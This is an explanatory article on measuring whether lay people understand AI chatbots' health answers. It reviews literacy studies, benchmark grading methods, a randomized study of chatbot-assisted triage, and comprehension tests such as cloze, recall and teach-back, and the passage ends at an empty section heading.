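# Measuring whether AI answers are understood by the people who ask

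## What does it mean to understand an answer, and how are AI answers graded now?

People ask AI chatbots about illness, medicines, the law, science and software, often without professional training in the field. Developers and researchers grade the answers mostly on whether they are correct, complete and safe. These grades don't measure comprehension, which is what a reader can correctly state, infer or do after reading an answer. Measuring that requires testing the reader. Research on comprehension draws on the psychology of reading and on several decades of work with patient leaflets, medicine labels and consent forms, so health has the longest record of such tests. One of the clearest tested whether people understood a seven-word instruction on a pill bottle.

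### The prescription-label study

Terry Davis of Louisiana State University, Michael Wolf of Northwestern University and colleagues published the study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in December 2006. They recruited 395 English-speaking adults from the waiting rooms of clinics serving mostly low-income patients in Shreveport, Chicago and Jackson, Michigan. On a 66-word reading test, 75 read at or below the US sixth-grade level (about age 11 or 12) and formed the low-literacy group, while 114 read at seventh- or eighth-grade level and formed the marginal group. The rest read at ninth-grade level or above.

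The researchers showed each patient the labels of five common medicines and asked, "How would you take this medicine?" They wrote down the replies word for word, and three physicians from separate institutions scored them, according to Patient Care Online's *Drug Labels Spell Trouble for Patients*. A reply counted as correct only if it covered every part of the instruction. By that standard, 63% of patients with low literacy, 51% with marginal literacy and 38% with adequate literacy misunderstood at least one label, according to *Literacy Affects Drug Label Reading*, MDedge's report from the conference where Davis presented the work.

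For one of the medicines, a cough remedy, the label read "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily." After asking patients to explain this instruction, the researchers gave them candy pills and asked them to count out a day's dose. Of the 75 patients in the low-literacy group, 53 (70.7%) stated the instruction correctly and 26 (34.7%) counted out the right number, so at least 27 could state the instruction but did not count out the right dose. The count was correct for 63% of the marginal-literacy group and 80% of the adequate-literacy group.

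The most common mistake was to take two pills a day. Wolf blamed the wording, though the researchers allowed that number skills played some part. Later results, which Davis described at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Standardizing medication labels*, favor Wolf's explanation. When the label read "take two pills in the morning and two pills in the evening", comprehension rose from 33% to 76% among patients with low literacy and from 71% to 92% among those with high literacy. The sum is the same in both versions, so trouble with arithmetic cannot explain most of the difference.

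The sample was poorer than the general population and mostly female, and nobody watched these patients take medicine at home. An editorial published with the study cited other research in which people who misunderstood their own label for warfarin, a blood thinner, had less safe results from the drug. The study's percentages should not be assumed to hold for people who use chatbots today. The useful finding is the gap between the same people's results on two tests of the same sentence.

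### Four levels of understanding

The psychologist Walter Kintsch developed an account of reading that helps explain that distance. In *Comprehension*, Kintsch and Rawson describe several levels at which a reader processes a text. At the linguistic level, the reader recognizes words and works out their roles in the sentence. The reader then combines the word meanings into idea units, or propositions, connects these with one another and groups them under larger topics. The result, called the textbase, represents the meaning as the text expresses it. The reader also builds a situation model, a mental model of what the text describes, by adding prior knowledge and personal goals to what is on the page.

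Kintsch and Rawson give the example of a passage on the valves of the heart, which explains that blood passes from the upper chambers to the lower ones through openings that work like trapdoors. A reader with a correct textbase can recite the passage and say that it is about valves. But a reader who does not bring to mind how the chambers are arranged cannot infer anything about how the heart works, and Kintsch and Rawson conclude that such a reader does not really understand the text. They treat the levels as a convenient way of talking and do not claim that the mind stores them separately. The scheme is still in use, and *Validating a Reading Comprehension Assessment for College Students* builds on the same three levels.

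Advice describes a situation that is partly the reader's own, and the reader is supposed to act on it. Understanding advice therefore has four levels: repeating the words, grasping what the text says, fitting it to one's own situation, and acting on it. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee, and the answer warns people with kidney disease to avoid it.

- **Repeating the words.** She can say the warning back.
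- **Grasping what the text says.** She can explain that the drug is unsuitable for a certain group of people.
- **Fitting it to her situation.** She realizes that the "reduced kidney function" her doctor mentioned last spring puts her in that group.
- **Acting on it.** She leaves the ibuprofen on the shelf and asks a pharmacist for something else.

Kintsch's account covers the first three. The fourth, action, matters most to a person's health, but it is a noisy sign of what they understood, because people also fail to act for reasons unrelated to comprehension. Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026), who worked with health chatbots in India, Kenya and South Africa, note in *SIM-UT* that some patients cannot afford the care or cannot miss a day's work. People can also do the right thing by luck.

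In the label study, a patient could state the instruction correctly by working at the first level alone. To count out the pills, the patient also had to picture a day with two separate doses. The count does not show where a patient went wrong, because one who put down two pills may have misread "twice daily" or may have read it correctly but failed to picture both doses. Counting out candy at a clinic table also only simulates the fourth level.

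### Health literacy, readability and the people who ask

Health literacy is a person's ability to find, understand and use health information, though how much that ability helps depends on what the person has to read. Readability is a property of the text. A readability formula estimates how difficult a text is from features a program can count, such as sentence and word length, and often gives the result as a US school grade.

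A text's readability score can easily differ from how well people understand it. The formula rates the "twice daily" label at sixth-grade level and the "morning and evening" version at seventh, though patients understood the second far better. A third version, with the clock times 8:00 a.m. and 6:00 p.m., rates as eighth grade, and patients understood it about as well as the second. Davis attributed the improvement to precision. Shorter warnings show the same mismatch. "Take with food" is at first-grade level, yet 16% of patients misunderstood it. Only 59% understood a warning to take a medicine with plenty of water, which doesn't specify how much.

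Trouble of this kind was common in the 2003 US national assessment, which Davis summarized for the National Academies. The assessment sorted adults into four bands: 12% were "proficient", the top band, 53% were "intermediate", and about a third were in the two lowest. Even in the intermediate band, one person in three could not work out from a label what time to take a medicine. In the lowest band, a third could not circle the date on an appointment slip. These figures are more than twenty years old and come from one country, so they indicate the scale of the problem better than they estimate today's rates. Education does not guarantee understanding either. Davis, a professor of medicine, came home from heart valve surgery with two bottles of the same blood thinner and different instructions on each.

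Some of the people in these bands now ask chatbots their questions. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 crowd workers, of whom 63, or about a fifth, had used a chatbot for health information, while nearly all had used search engines. Of the 63, 30 had followed the advice and 12 had checked it against another source. Both rates were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. Crowd workers are comfortable with computers and chatbot use has grown since the survey, so a fifth is a poor estimate of the share of people who use chatbots this way now. The low rate of checking is perhaps more informative, because readers who don't check an answer are unlikely to discover that they misunderstood it. Mittal and colleagues cite an analysis of half a million real conversations with a general-purpose chatbot, in which people asked about symptoms, treatments and where to go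 for care.

### Four ways of grading an AI answer

The four usual methods of grading AI answers developed separately from this research. They are exam questions, expert ratings, rubrics and preference votes.

The simplest way to grade AI answers is with an exam. The model answers multiple-choice questions, often from a medical licensing test, and a program checks its choices against the answer key. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026) describes such tests as measuring recall and single-step reasoning. It also recounts how quickly scores rose on MedQA, the best known of these tests, where Google's Med-PaLM models reached 86.5%. Many such tests no longer distinguish between strong models. The InclusionMed Collaboration (2026), in *InclusionMed*, ran eight models on eight shortlisted medical benchmarks and dropped three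 tests of medical knowledge because the scores had clustered near the maximum.

A high exam score is good evidence that a model has the knowledge, but the model answers each multiple-choice question with a letter, which no reader has to make sense of. Exam questions are also more clearly written than what a worried person is likely to type. Users of the chatbots that Mittal and colleagues studied sent misspelled one-word replies, mixed languages and changed the subject.

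In expert rating, a professional reads a whole free-text answer and scores it, typically on a short scale, for accuracy, completeness or safety. This takes time, and experts disagree. The same *rubric-based controlled comparison* cites ER-Reason, a benchmark of emergency-room cases, in which physicians gave a final diagnosis exactly the same score only 52.6% of the time. Kintsch's account implies a further difficulty in rating comprehension. Expert graders already have the knowledge that a lay user lacks, so they form a situation model without effort, whether or not the text helps, and would have to imagine being without one.

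A rubric breaks the expert's judgment into smaller decisions. It lists criteria, each worth points, and the grader decides on them one at a time. More important criteria are worth more points. In *WHBench* (2026), a women's health test with 23 criteria, an answer gains 6 points for meeting one safety criterion and loses 5 for failing it, but loses only 1 for failing a formatting criterion. With such weights, a well-presented but dangerous answer cannot score well.

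Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, show how the method works at scale. Physicians in China prepared 2,500 cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria, and 1,004 of the cases are questions of the kind that patients, relatives or carers ask. Another language model, GPT-5.1, does the marking. It receives the case, the answer and a single criterion, returns true or false with a short reason, and repeats this for all 30. To decide what counts as adequate coverage, Zheng and colleagues had physicians write their own answers to 285 of the cases and had other physicians mark them. Those answers met 10.19 criteria on average, so the threshold became 10. An answer that meets *s* criteria then earns this share of full credit:

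credit = max(0, *s* − 9) / 21

Nine criteria earn nothing, ten earn about 5%, twenty earn 52% and all thirty earn 100%. Eleven leading models averaged between 17.8% and 32.9%.

Practicing doctors, answering in their own way, met on average about a third of the criteria other doctors had listed. In *WHBench*, the experts' answers averaged 94 words, while model answers typically ran to between 200 and 500. Rubrics of this sort reward coverage, but they don't measure whether a patient takes away more from an answer that covers twenty points than from one that covers ten.

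A model can probably stand in for an expert grader about as well as another expert could. Zheng and colleagues compared two groups of physicians on 82,500 yes-or-no decisions, using a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. The two groups agreed at 0.77 on average. GPT-5.1 agreed with one group at 0.78 and with the other at 0.74, although it was stricter than either, passing 37% of criteria where the physicians passed 51% and 54%. Whether a model or an expert does the grading, no lay person reads any of the answers to the 1,004 lay questions. A rubric may include criteria on clear communication, but an expert or a model decides whether the answer meets them.

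Preference votes come closest to involving the person who asked. A voter compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The voter may be a paid annotator with guidelines or a member of the public who typed the question. Developers collect many of these votes and use them to rank and train models.

Training usually goes through a reward model, which learns to predict the votes. It takes in a question and an answer and puts out a single number. The standard way to connect these numbers with votes is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. If answers A and B receive the scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), then the predicted chance that a voter picks A is

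P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

When two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a voter will prefer either one. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded votes as closely as possible. The developer then has the chatbot write new answers, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. This step usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the chatbot's original behavior.

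This procedure records only which of two answers a person chose, so a vote from someone who misread both is recorded the same way as a vote from someone who understood both. The reward model learns to favor whatever features winning answers tend to have, and comprehension affects it only to the extent that people vote for answers they have correctly understood.

Rubrics have also started to serve as rewards in training. The *rubric-based controlled comparison* describes 2025 work by Gunjal and colleagues that used weighted criteria as the training signal. Models trained this way improved on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, compared with models whose reward came from ratings on a scale. When rubrics are used as rewards, training does not directly reward a chatbot for learning anything the rubrics leave out.

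*InclusionMed* screened 388 medical benchmarks published between May 2023 and September 2026 on six criteria, kept four and added one of its own. None of the five is mainly about helping patients and the public, and the column for that group is blank for all 22 models in the results table. Such a test may still exist, because the screening also removed benchmarks over licenses, missing materials or scores that failed to separate the models, and HealthBench was removed for the last reason. One of the remaining benchmarks does score patient communication, and the ten highest-ranked models all did better on that than on any other kind of medical expertise. Clinicians supplied that benchmark's questions, and physicians wrote its grading criteria.

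## How much of a correct answer reaches the person who asked?

Medical benchmarks score what a chatbot writes, but Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) scored what people concluded after using one. Their randomized study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*), gave the same medical cases to three chatbots working alone and to members of the public who had those chatbots to help them. The chatbots alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while the people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%.

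### The Oxford study

Three doctors wrote ten short cases, including a bleed on the brain, a blood clot in the lung, gallstones, pneumonia and a common cold. They revised each case until all three agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, the hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case, and the researchers pooled these lists into an answer key. The cases addressed the reader as "you" and included irrelevant details of lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to pick out what mattered.

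Between August and October 2024 the team, based at the Oxford Internet Institute, recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The sample matched the national population on the main demographic measures. The researchers randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each person worked through up to two cases, which gave 600 responses per group.

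For each case, everyone said which healthcare service they needed and which medical conditions they considered relevant to that choice. The service had to match the doctors' choice exactly. The conditions counted as correct if at least one matched the answer key, with no penalty for wrong guesses, and the matching program tolerated misspellings. People listed only 1.33 conditions on average, which limited how much this lenient scoring helped them.

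The researchers also gave each model the full text of every case 60 times and asked it the same questions. Later, they searched the users' conversations for any relevant condition the model had mentioned.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full case | Mentioned one in conversation with a user | Chose the right course of action, given the full case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
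| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People in the control group were more likely than the chatbot users to name a relevant condition. Their odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did. The chatbot users chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, and the differences from the control group were no larger than chance would explain. Across all four groups, 43% of these choices were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

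Bean and colleagues write on their project's web page that "chatbots still make terrible doctors" and that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment. Their result for identifying conditions supports that, but their result for choosing a course of action, which matters more to someone who is ill, shows only that these chatbots gave no detectable help.

### Where the information was lost

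Part of the loss occurred before the chatbot answered. Given the whole case, the models nearly always named a relevant condition, but in conversation they mentioned one only 66% to 73% of the time. Llama 3's rate fell by 32 percentage points. Command R+, the weakest of the three alone, fell by 18 and had the highest rate in conversation. More was lost afterwards, when users left a relevant condition out of their final answer even though the chatbot had mentioned it.

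Dividing the users' 34.5% by the models' 66% to 73% gives about half, but this overstates the share of correct suggestions that users took up if some users named a relevant condition that the chatbot never mentioned. Suppose that the chatbot mentions a relevant condition in 67 of 100 conversations, and that 34 final answers contain one. If all 34 come from those 67 conversations, the rate is 51%. But if the people in the other 33 conversations did as well unaided as the control group, they supplied 15 or 16 of the 34, and the rate falls to about 28%. Even a match among the 67 does not prove that the person got the condition from the chatbot, since they may have thought of it while reading the case.

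Subtraction is safer because it gives a minimum that holds whatever happened in the other conversations. If 67 conversations contained a relevant condition and only 34 final answers did, then at least 33 people had one in their conversation and did not report it. The study's figures give a minimum of 31% of conversations for GPT-4o and 39% for Command R+, each with a margin of about six points.

### How much of the loss is failed comprehension?

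Bean and colleagues did not ask participants to explain what the chatbot had told them, so the study can't distinguish those who misunderstood an answer from those who understood it but disagreed. It does give some idea of the other causes.

Incomplete questions are the best documented. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, one for each pairing of model and case. In 16 of them, the first message gave only part of the information needed, and in 7 of those 16 the user mentioned further symptoms later. Press coverage emphasized this count, and The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) attributed about half of the mistakes to user error. A sample of 30 is too small to support that claim, because it is consistent with a true share of incomplete first messages anywhere between about 36% and 70%. Calling this "user error" also implies that lay people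 should know which symptoms matter. Doctors interview their patients because they don't assume this.

The chatbots also gave bad advice. Two people described a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. In another conversation, the chatbot recommended a partial US phone number and Australia's emergency line. In two of the 30 conversations, the chatbot started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones as the user gave more detail.

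Bad advice may explain most of the failures to choose the right course of action. The models chose correctly in only 56.3% of cases when they had the full text, so a user who described everything and followed the advice exactly would still have been wrong about 44% of the time. Llama 3 alone did not do measurably better than the people who used it.

The evidence on how people chose among suggestions comes closest to showing a failure of comprehension. A chatbot mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of them were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions that users put in their final answers, 38.7% were on it. Picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have scored about 34%, so participants could barely tell the good suggestions from the bad. They may well have known what each suggestion meant but failed at the third of the four levels of understanding set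 out earlier, which is fitting it to the symptoms in the case. But an answer that offers two wrong conditions for every right one, with no workable way to choose between them, is also a poor answer, even though a grader who checked only whether the right condition appeared would pass it.

Distrust is the hardest cause to measure. One participant seems to have held back information to test the chatbot. Two others trusted it too much and treated it like a person, and one of them said "the AI seemed pretty confident". In interviews for *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that people use such tools to gather and analyze information but put it together and make the decision themselves. Someone who works this way can leave out a suggestion they understood.

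Failed comprehension could account for much or little of the loss after the chatbot answered, but it cannot explain the 27% to 34% of conversations in which no relevant condition came up.

### Exam scores and simulated patients

A developer could not have predicted these results from either of the usual substitutes for human participants. Bean and colleagues had the three models answer 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, the licensing-exam benchmark. The models mostly cleared the 60% pass mark. In all 30 pairings of model and case, the exam score was higher than the rate at which users named a relevant condition, and in several pairings the model scored above 80% while users scored below 20%. The two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated, which matters more than the expected gap between them, because a developer could not have used the exam even to find out which cases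 would go badly.

The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model, GPT-4o, and told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge. In each of 300 conversations, they gave it a case and had it consult one of the three chatbots. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, well above the human figures. They were also far too uniform, since in 26 of the 30 pairings of case and chatbot, all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

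A simulation that overstates the chatbot's performance could still be useful if it ranked the cases correctly. To test this, the researchers fitted a line that predicts human scores from simulated ones. A slope of 1 would mean that human scores rise by one point for each point in the simulated scores, and a slope of 0 would mean that the two are unrelated. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for courses of action and between −0.17 and −0.01 for conditions. The simulation used one prompt and one 2024 model to play the patient, so these results are stronger evidence against this simulation than against simulated users in general.

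### Acted symptoms, paid participants and old models

StatsChat's *Medical chatbots* (2026) notes that the participants were pretending to be patients. Someone who reads "you have a persistent headache" has to decide which lines of the text to pass on, while a real patient can answer questions that no text covers. Real patients may also be frightened or in pain, which the researchers left out to limit the risk to participants. Acting could therefore have made the results either worse or better than they would be in real use.

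People also seem to ask incomplete questions when the symptoms are their own rather than acted. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, offered users of the Fitbit health app in the United States a chatbot built on the company's Gemini model. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 people completed at least one conversation about their symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned them to five versions of the chatbot. One let the user lead, as ordinary chatbots do, and the other four asked follow-up questions. For 1,228 people who reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider, the researchers checked whether the chatbot's top five diagnoses included it. The versions that asked standard medical-history questions included it 78% of the time, and those that chose their own questions 72%. On average, the four versions that asked follow-up questions were about 28% more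 accurate than the one that let the user lead.

Those percentages describe the chatbot's list. The study ended with a satisfaction survey and a question about diagnosis, so it does not show what people took away from the list. A person given five candidate explanations has to choose among them, and Bean's participants did little better than chance at that kind of choice. Breda and colleagues also acknowledge that the reported diagnoses may be wrong or out of date.

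The low pay in Bean's study is a smaller worry, because low effort cannot easily explain why the chatbot users did worse than the control group. Participants in both groups earned £2.25 each and may not have tried very hard, but the control group still named more relevant conditions. Effort could still matter if a conversation takes more of it than a search.

The age of the models is a more serious objection. The Star reported that an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had retired the model in the study and that its current models answer health questions much better. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether users will benefit. The old models already named conditions correctly 94.9% of the time when given the full case, so more medical knowledge could improve that result only slightly. A newer model could help people more by asking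 about symptoms they leave out or by suggesting fewer wrong conditions. The old models had more room to improve their medical judgment when recommending a course of action.

Most later studies with newer models measure something other than what people conclude. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, also from Google, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 130 US adults ask two chatbots a health question of their own. One was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other was a version of it that the researchers had adapted to ask about the person's situation. Without knowing which was which, participants preferred the adapted version for helpfulness, relevance, efficiency and fit to their situation. In the team's earlier interviews, people had valued such questions even when they delayed the answer by several turns. This is good evidence that users will tolerate a chatbot's questions, but Sayres and colleagues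 collected ratings and did not test comprehension.

Two smaller studies looked at answer quality. In one led by Penn State researchers, 34 faculty members, staff and students submitted 212 everyday health questions, and about 76% of the answers were accurate, according to ICT&health's *AI chatbots still fall short as digital doctors*. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) compared the ratings of five physicians and ten lay people. The physicians saw clear differences between ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, while the lay people rated all three favorably and about equally. With ChatGPT, the answers that physicians scored as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand. This suggests that a better answer may not be a clearer one, though ten lay raters, half of them studying for a bachelor's degree, are too few to be conclusive.

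The closest thing to a repeat of the Oxford study is a larger trial in China, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. Its registry entry lists it as completed but gives no results. The 6,360 participants each read one of 48 short cases, wrote down up to three possible causes and chose a level of care. They then consulted either a DeepSeek model or a search engine and answered again. Because participants also answered before using the tool, the design can show which correct conditions they already had in mind and which they added afterward, which Bean's figures cannot. The trial excluded people who finished in under six minutes with the chatbot but only those who finished in under three with the search engine, which may complicate the comparison.

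Few studies test advice that has consequences for a real patient. In a commentary on a trial of a chatbot that helps patients move from primary to specialist care, Basu (2026) notes that most clinical evaluations of language models still use simulated settings.

### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

A 2026 dispute over OpenAI's ChatGPT Health showed how much a score can change before any lay user is involved. Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested the product on triage, the decision about how urgently a person needs care. They reported that it under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the case required. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the test did not reflect typical use, in which users are expected to ask follow-up questions and supply more context (Advisory Board, 2026).

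In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how Ramaswamy's team arrived at the 51.6% figure. The prompts required the chatbot to choose one of four letters, rely only on the message and ask no clarifying questions. The figure came from 33 of 64 answers, which covered four written cases and two diagnoses, asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33, and a physician who reviewed the asthma cases for Fraile Navarro's team did not agree that they called for the emergency department.

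The team then ran the four cases through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They did not include ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in Australia, where they work. With the original prompt, the models under-triaged 17% of the time. When the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might put them and let the models answer freely, the rate was 50%. When they kept the rewritten message but required the models to answer with a single letter, the rate was 21%.

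Fraile Navarro and colleagues now say that natural conversation does not always improve the models' performance, revising a claim in an earlier version of their paper. The format can raise or lower the score. On an asthma case that the team wrote, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a lettered option and in all 25 when it could answer freely. The models generated new answers for each format, so the design cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it.

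On the four emergency cases, every free-text answer that counted as under-triage recommended same-day care, and most attached conditions. A typical answer to the ketoacidosis case without laboratory results told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or checking was impossible. Two language models acting as judges had to assign this advice a letter representing a level of urgency, and they often chose the letter for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. At home, the patient has to interpret the advice, so its safety depends on whether a worried person reads as far as the condition, understands it and can take the measurement. Neither team included a patient or any other lay reader in its test.

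### Before the question is clear

The Oxford study and the ChatGPT Health tests started from cases that doctors or researchers had already organized. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the risk comes earlier, while the patient's concern is still vague or wrongly framed. They use the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between such a concern and a problem a clinician could work with. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. In a 1975 British outpatient study that Hua and colleagues cite, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and history alone matched the final one in 66 of 80 new patients.

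To test what chatbots do at this stage, physicians wrote four conversations that open with messages like "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning" and reveal the danger only in later turns. The researchers ran each conversation on three models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 9 of the 12 resulting conversations, the first reply gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. The other three opened with "chest hurt", and all three models replied with warnings and questions. Several of the nine replies also asked questions, and Hua and colleagues note that early advice is not always unsafe. But they worry that a patient who sees a page about fluids and bland food may close the chat before reaching the questions at the bottom.

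A short instruction to ask first and advise later stopped the models from giving advice before the patient had answered any questions, which they had done in 9 conversations without it. With the instruction, 10 of the 12 conversations included a summary that the patient could read to a clinician, up from none. The test used four scripted cases, each run once per model, so it can show that this behavior occurs and that an instruction can change it, but not how common it is among real users.

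The instruction was less effective at getting the models to ask the most important question. In the vomiting case, the patient has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection. Without the instruction, none of the three models asked about long-term illness or regular medicines in its first reply, and only one did with it. A patient using either of the other two would have had to realize that the missed injection was worth mentioning.

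## How is comprehension tested?

Researchers can test comprehension in several ways, although the Oxford researchers did not ask participants what the chatbot's answer meant. A reader can fill in missing words, answer multiple-choice questions, write down what they remember, explain the advice to someone else, or apply it to a person the text does not mention. These tasks test different levels of understanding, so the same reader can pass one and fail another, as the patients counting out candy pills did.

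### The cloze test

The cloze test takes the least work to prepare because it needs no questions. The American researcher Wilson Taylor introduced it in 1953 as an alternative to readability formulas and named it after "closure", the tendency to see an unfinished shape as complete. *Seventy Years of Cloze Testing* (Špetla and Foltýnek, 2026) describes the standard procedure. The tester takes a passage of about 300 words and usually leaves the first and last sentences whole. The tester then replaces every fifth, seventh or twelfth word with a blank of fixed length, starting at a random point in the second sentence. Readers who have not seen the passage write a word in each blank. Exact scoring accepts only the original word, allowing for small spelling mistakes, and the score is the percentage of blanks restored. Some testers accept any word that fits, which matters most for people reading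 in a second language.

A program can turn any text into a cloze test, and the choice of blanks doesn't depend on what the tester thinks is important in the text. Unlike the result of a readability formula, a cloze score also depends on what the reader already knows. Taylor found that Air Force trainees' cloze scores correlated strongly with their scores on both comprehension tests and an intelligence test, so a high cloze score may reflect the reader's ability as much as the text's clarity.

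At least 16 of the studies that Špetla and Foltýnek reviewed tested whether cloze scores depend on information outside the sentence containing the blank, and all but three found that they do. Critics have long suspected that readers fill the blanks from grammar and neighboring words alone, and the psychologist John Carroll argued in 1971 that people could do so even in meaningless material. The quality of a cloze test also varies greatly with the passage. *Three Strategies for "Tailoring" Cloze Tests in Secondary EFL* cites a 1993 study in which 2,298 students at Japanese universities took 50 cloze tests made from randomly chosen library passages. The correlation between cloze scores and an outside measure of ability ranged from 0 to 0.71.

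Advice poses a more basic problem for the standard cloze test, because the most informative words are the hardest to restore. In "Do not take more than six tablets in 24 hours," almost anyone can restore "than", but a reader who doesn't already know the limit cannot restore "six", however clear the sentence is. The test therefore shows much more about how well a text fits what readers already know and expect than about what they learn from it. A tester could let people read the answer first and then blank out only the words that matter, but choosing those words would again depend on the tester's judgment.

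### Multiple-choice questions and free recall

To write a multiple-choice question, the tester asks about a fact from the text and supplies one correct option and several plausible wrong ones. A program can score the replies, and every reader faces the same task. If the tester bases the wrong options on mistakes people really make, a reader's choice can also show what they misunderstood. For the label that read "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily", one wrong option should be two tablets a day.

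The options in a multiple-choice question give readers help they don't get at home. A reader may recognize the right instruction in a list without being able to produce it, and some readers will guess it. Testers can make guessing harder by asking readers to select every option that applies. A reader who decides at random whether to mark each of four options has one chance in 16 of getting them all right, compared with one in four on a question with one right answer. *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) used this format in a study of plain-language summaries of medical research.

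In a free recall test, the reader puts the text away and writes or says everything they remember, with no answer options to choose from. The tester divides the text beforehand into idea units, much like Kintsch's propositions, and scorers count how many appear in the reply. Free recall can expose errors that a question writer would not have thought of, such as mistaking a warning about kidney disease for a statement that the drug treats it.

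Omissions are harder to interpret, since a reader may have forgotten a fact, thought it too obvious to mention or got tired of writing. A reader with a good memory can also reproduce the wording of a text without understanding much of the situation it describes. *Teach-back* (Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues, 2020) cites studies in which patients accurately recalled less than half of what they had been told about medicines and diet. Those patients may have understood more than that when they were told.

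### Teach-back

In teach-back, a clinical version of the recall test, the clinician asks the patient to explain in their own words what they have been told and what they will do, corrects any mistakes, and asks again until the explanation is right. According to *Tool: Teach-Back*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), patients who are only asked "Do you understand?" often say yes when they don't, because they are embarrassed or mistakenly think they understand. Teach-back requires patients to do more than repeat what they heard, according to AHRQ's *Guide to Improving Patient Safety in Primary Care Settings*.

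To measure comprehension, a researcher has to record a person's first explanation and score it against a list of facts before correcting anything, because corrections teach the person the answer. In one study of 42 hospital patients with lung disease, 86% used an inhaler correctly after one round of teach-back, and all of them did after two. A test that counted only the final attempt would have scored every patient as correct.

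Most research on teach-back concerns its value as a way of teaching. Talevski and colleagues found 20 studies published up to July 2019, nine of them randomized trials, and 19 reported a benefit. These results probably overstate the benefit. The reviewers rated only four studies as strong and seven as weak, and they searched only published work, where favorable results are more common. Some teach-back groups also received much more attention. In a breast cancer trial, patients had 8 to 11 education sessions of up to two hours each, so their improvement cannot be credited to teach-back alone.

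More recent reviews are less favorable. Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı (2026), in *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare*, reviewed nine randomized trials with 1,299 participants. They had moderate confidence that programs including teach-back help caregivers measure a child's medicine correctly, and low confidence that these programs improve knowledge of the medicine. Several of the programs also included pictures, plain language or a dosing syringe. One trial tested teach-back separately by giving 85 caregivers the same illustrated advice on how much toothpaste a child needs and adding teach-back for about half of them. Teach-back made no statistically significant difference to the amount they used. Şenol and colleagues also report a 2026 meta-analysis by Vick and colleagues that found no consistent effect on knowledge.

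Asking people to explain an answer in their own words, known as teach-back, can test comprehension if the first explanation is scored, even if the method is doubtful as a way of teaching. That explanation shows what a person would tell a relative or do that evening, without hints. But someone has to listen to each explanation and score it, and articulate people will tend to look as though they understand more.

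### Applying the answer to a new case

The remaining method tests whether readers can use what they read. The tester takes a rule from the answer, describes a person or situation that the answer does not mention, and asks what should happen next. For the ibuprofen warning, the case might be a neighbor whose kidneys are not working well. The wording should differ from the answer's so that readers cannot succeed by matching words. The tester should also include cases where the warning does not apply, because otherwise a reader who always says "ask a doctor" would get full marks.

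The task can also be physical. In a 2024 trial included in the review by Şenol and colleagues, researchers observed how caregivers measured a child's liquid medicine at home about two days after leaving the hospital. This kind of test comes close to the fourth level of understanding, action, but it requires more than comprehension, since a caregiver can understand the instruction and still misread the syringe. Pairing each case with a plain question about the same fact helps show where the failure occurred. If someone can state that people with kidney disease should ask a doctor first but tells the neighbor to go ahead, they understood the text but failed to apply it to the neighbor's situation.

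### Describing the readers

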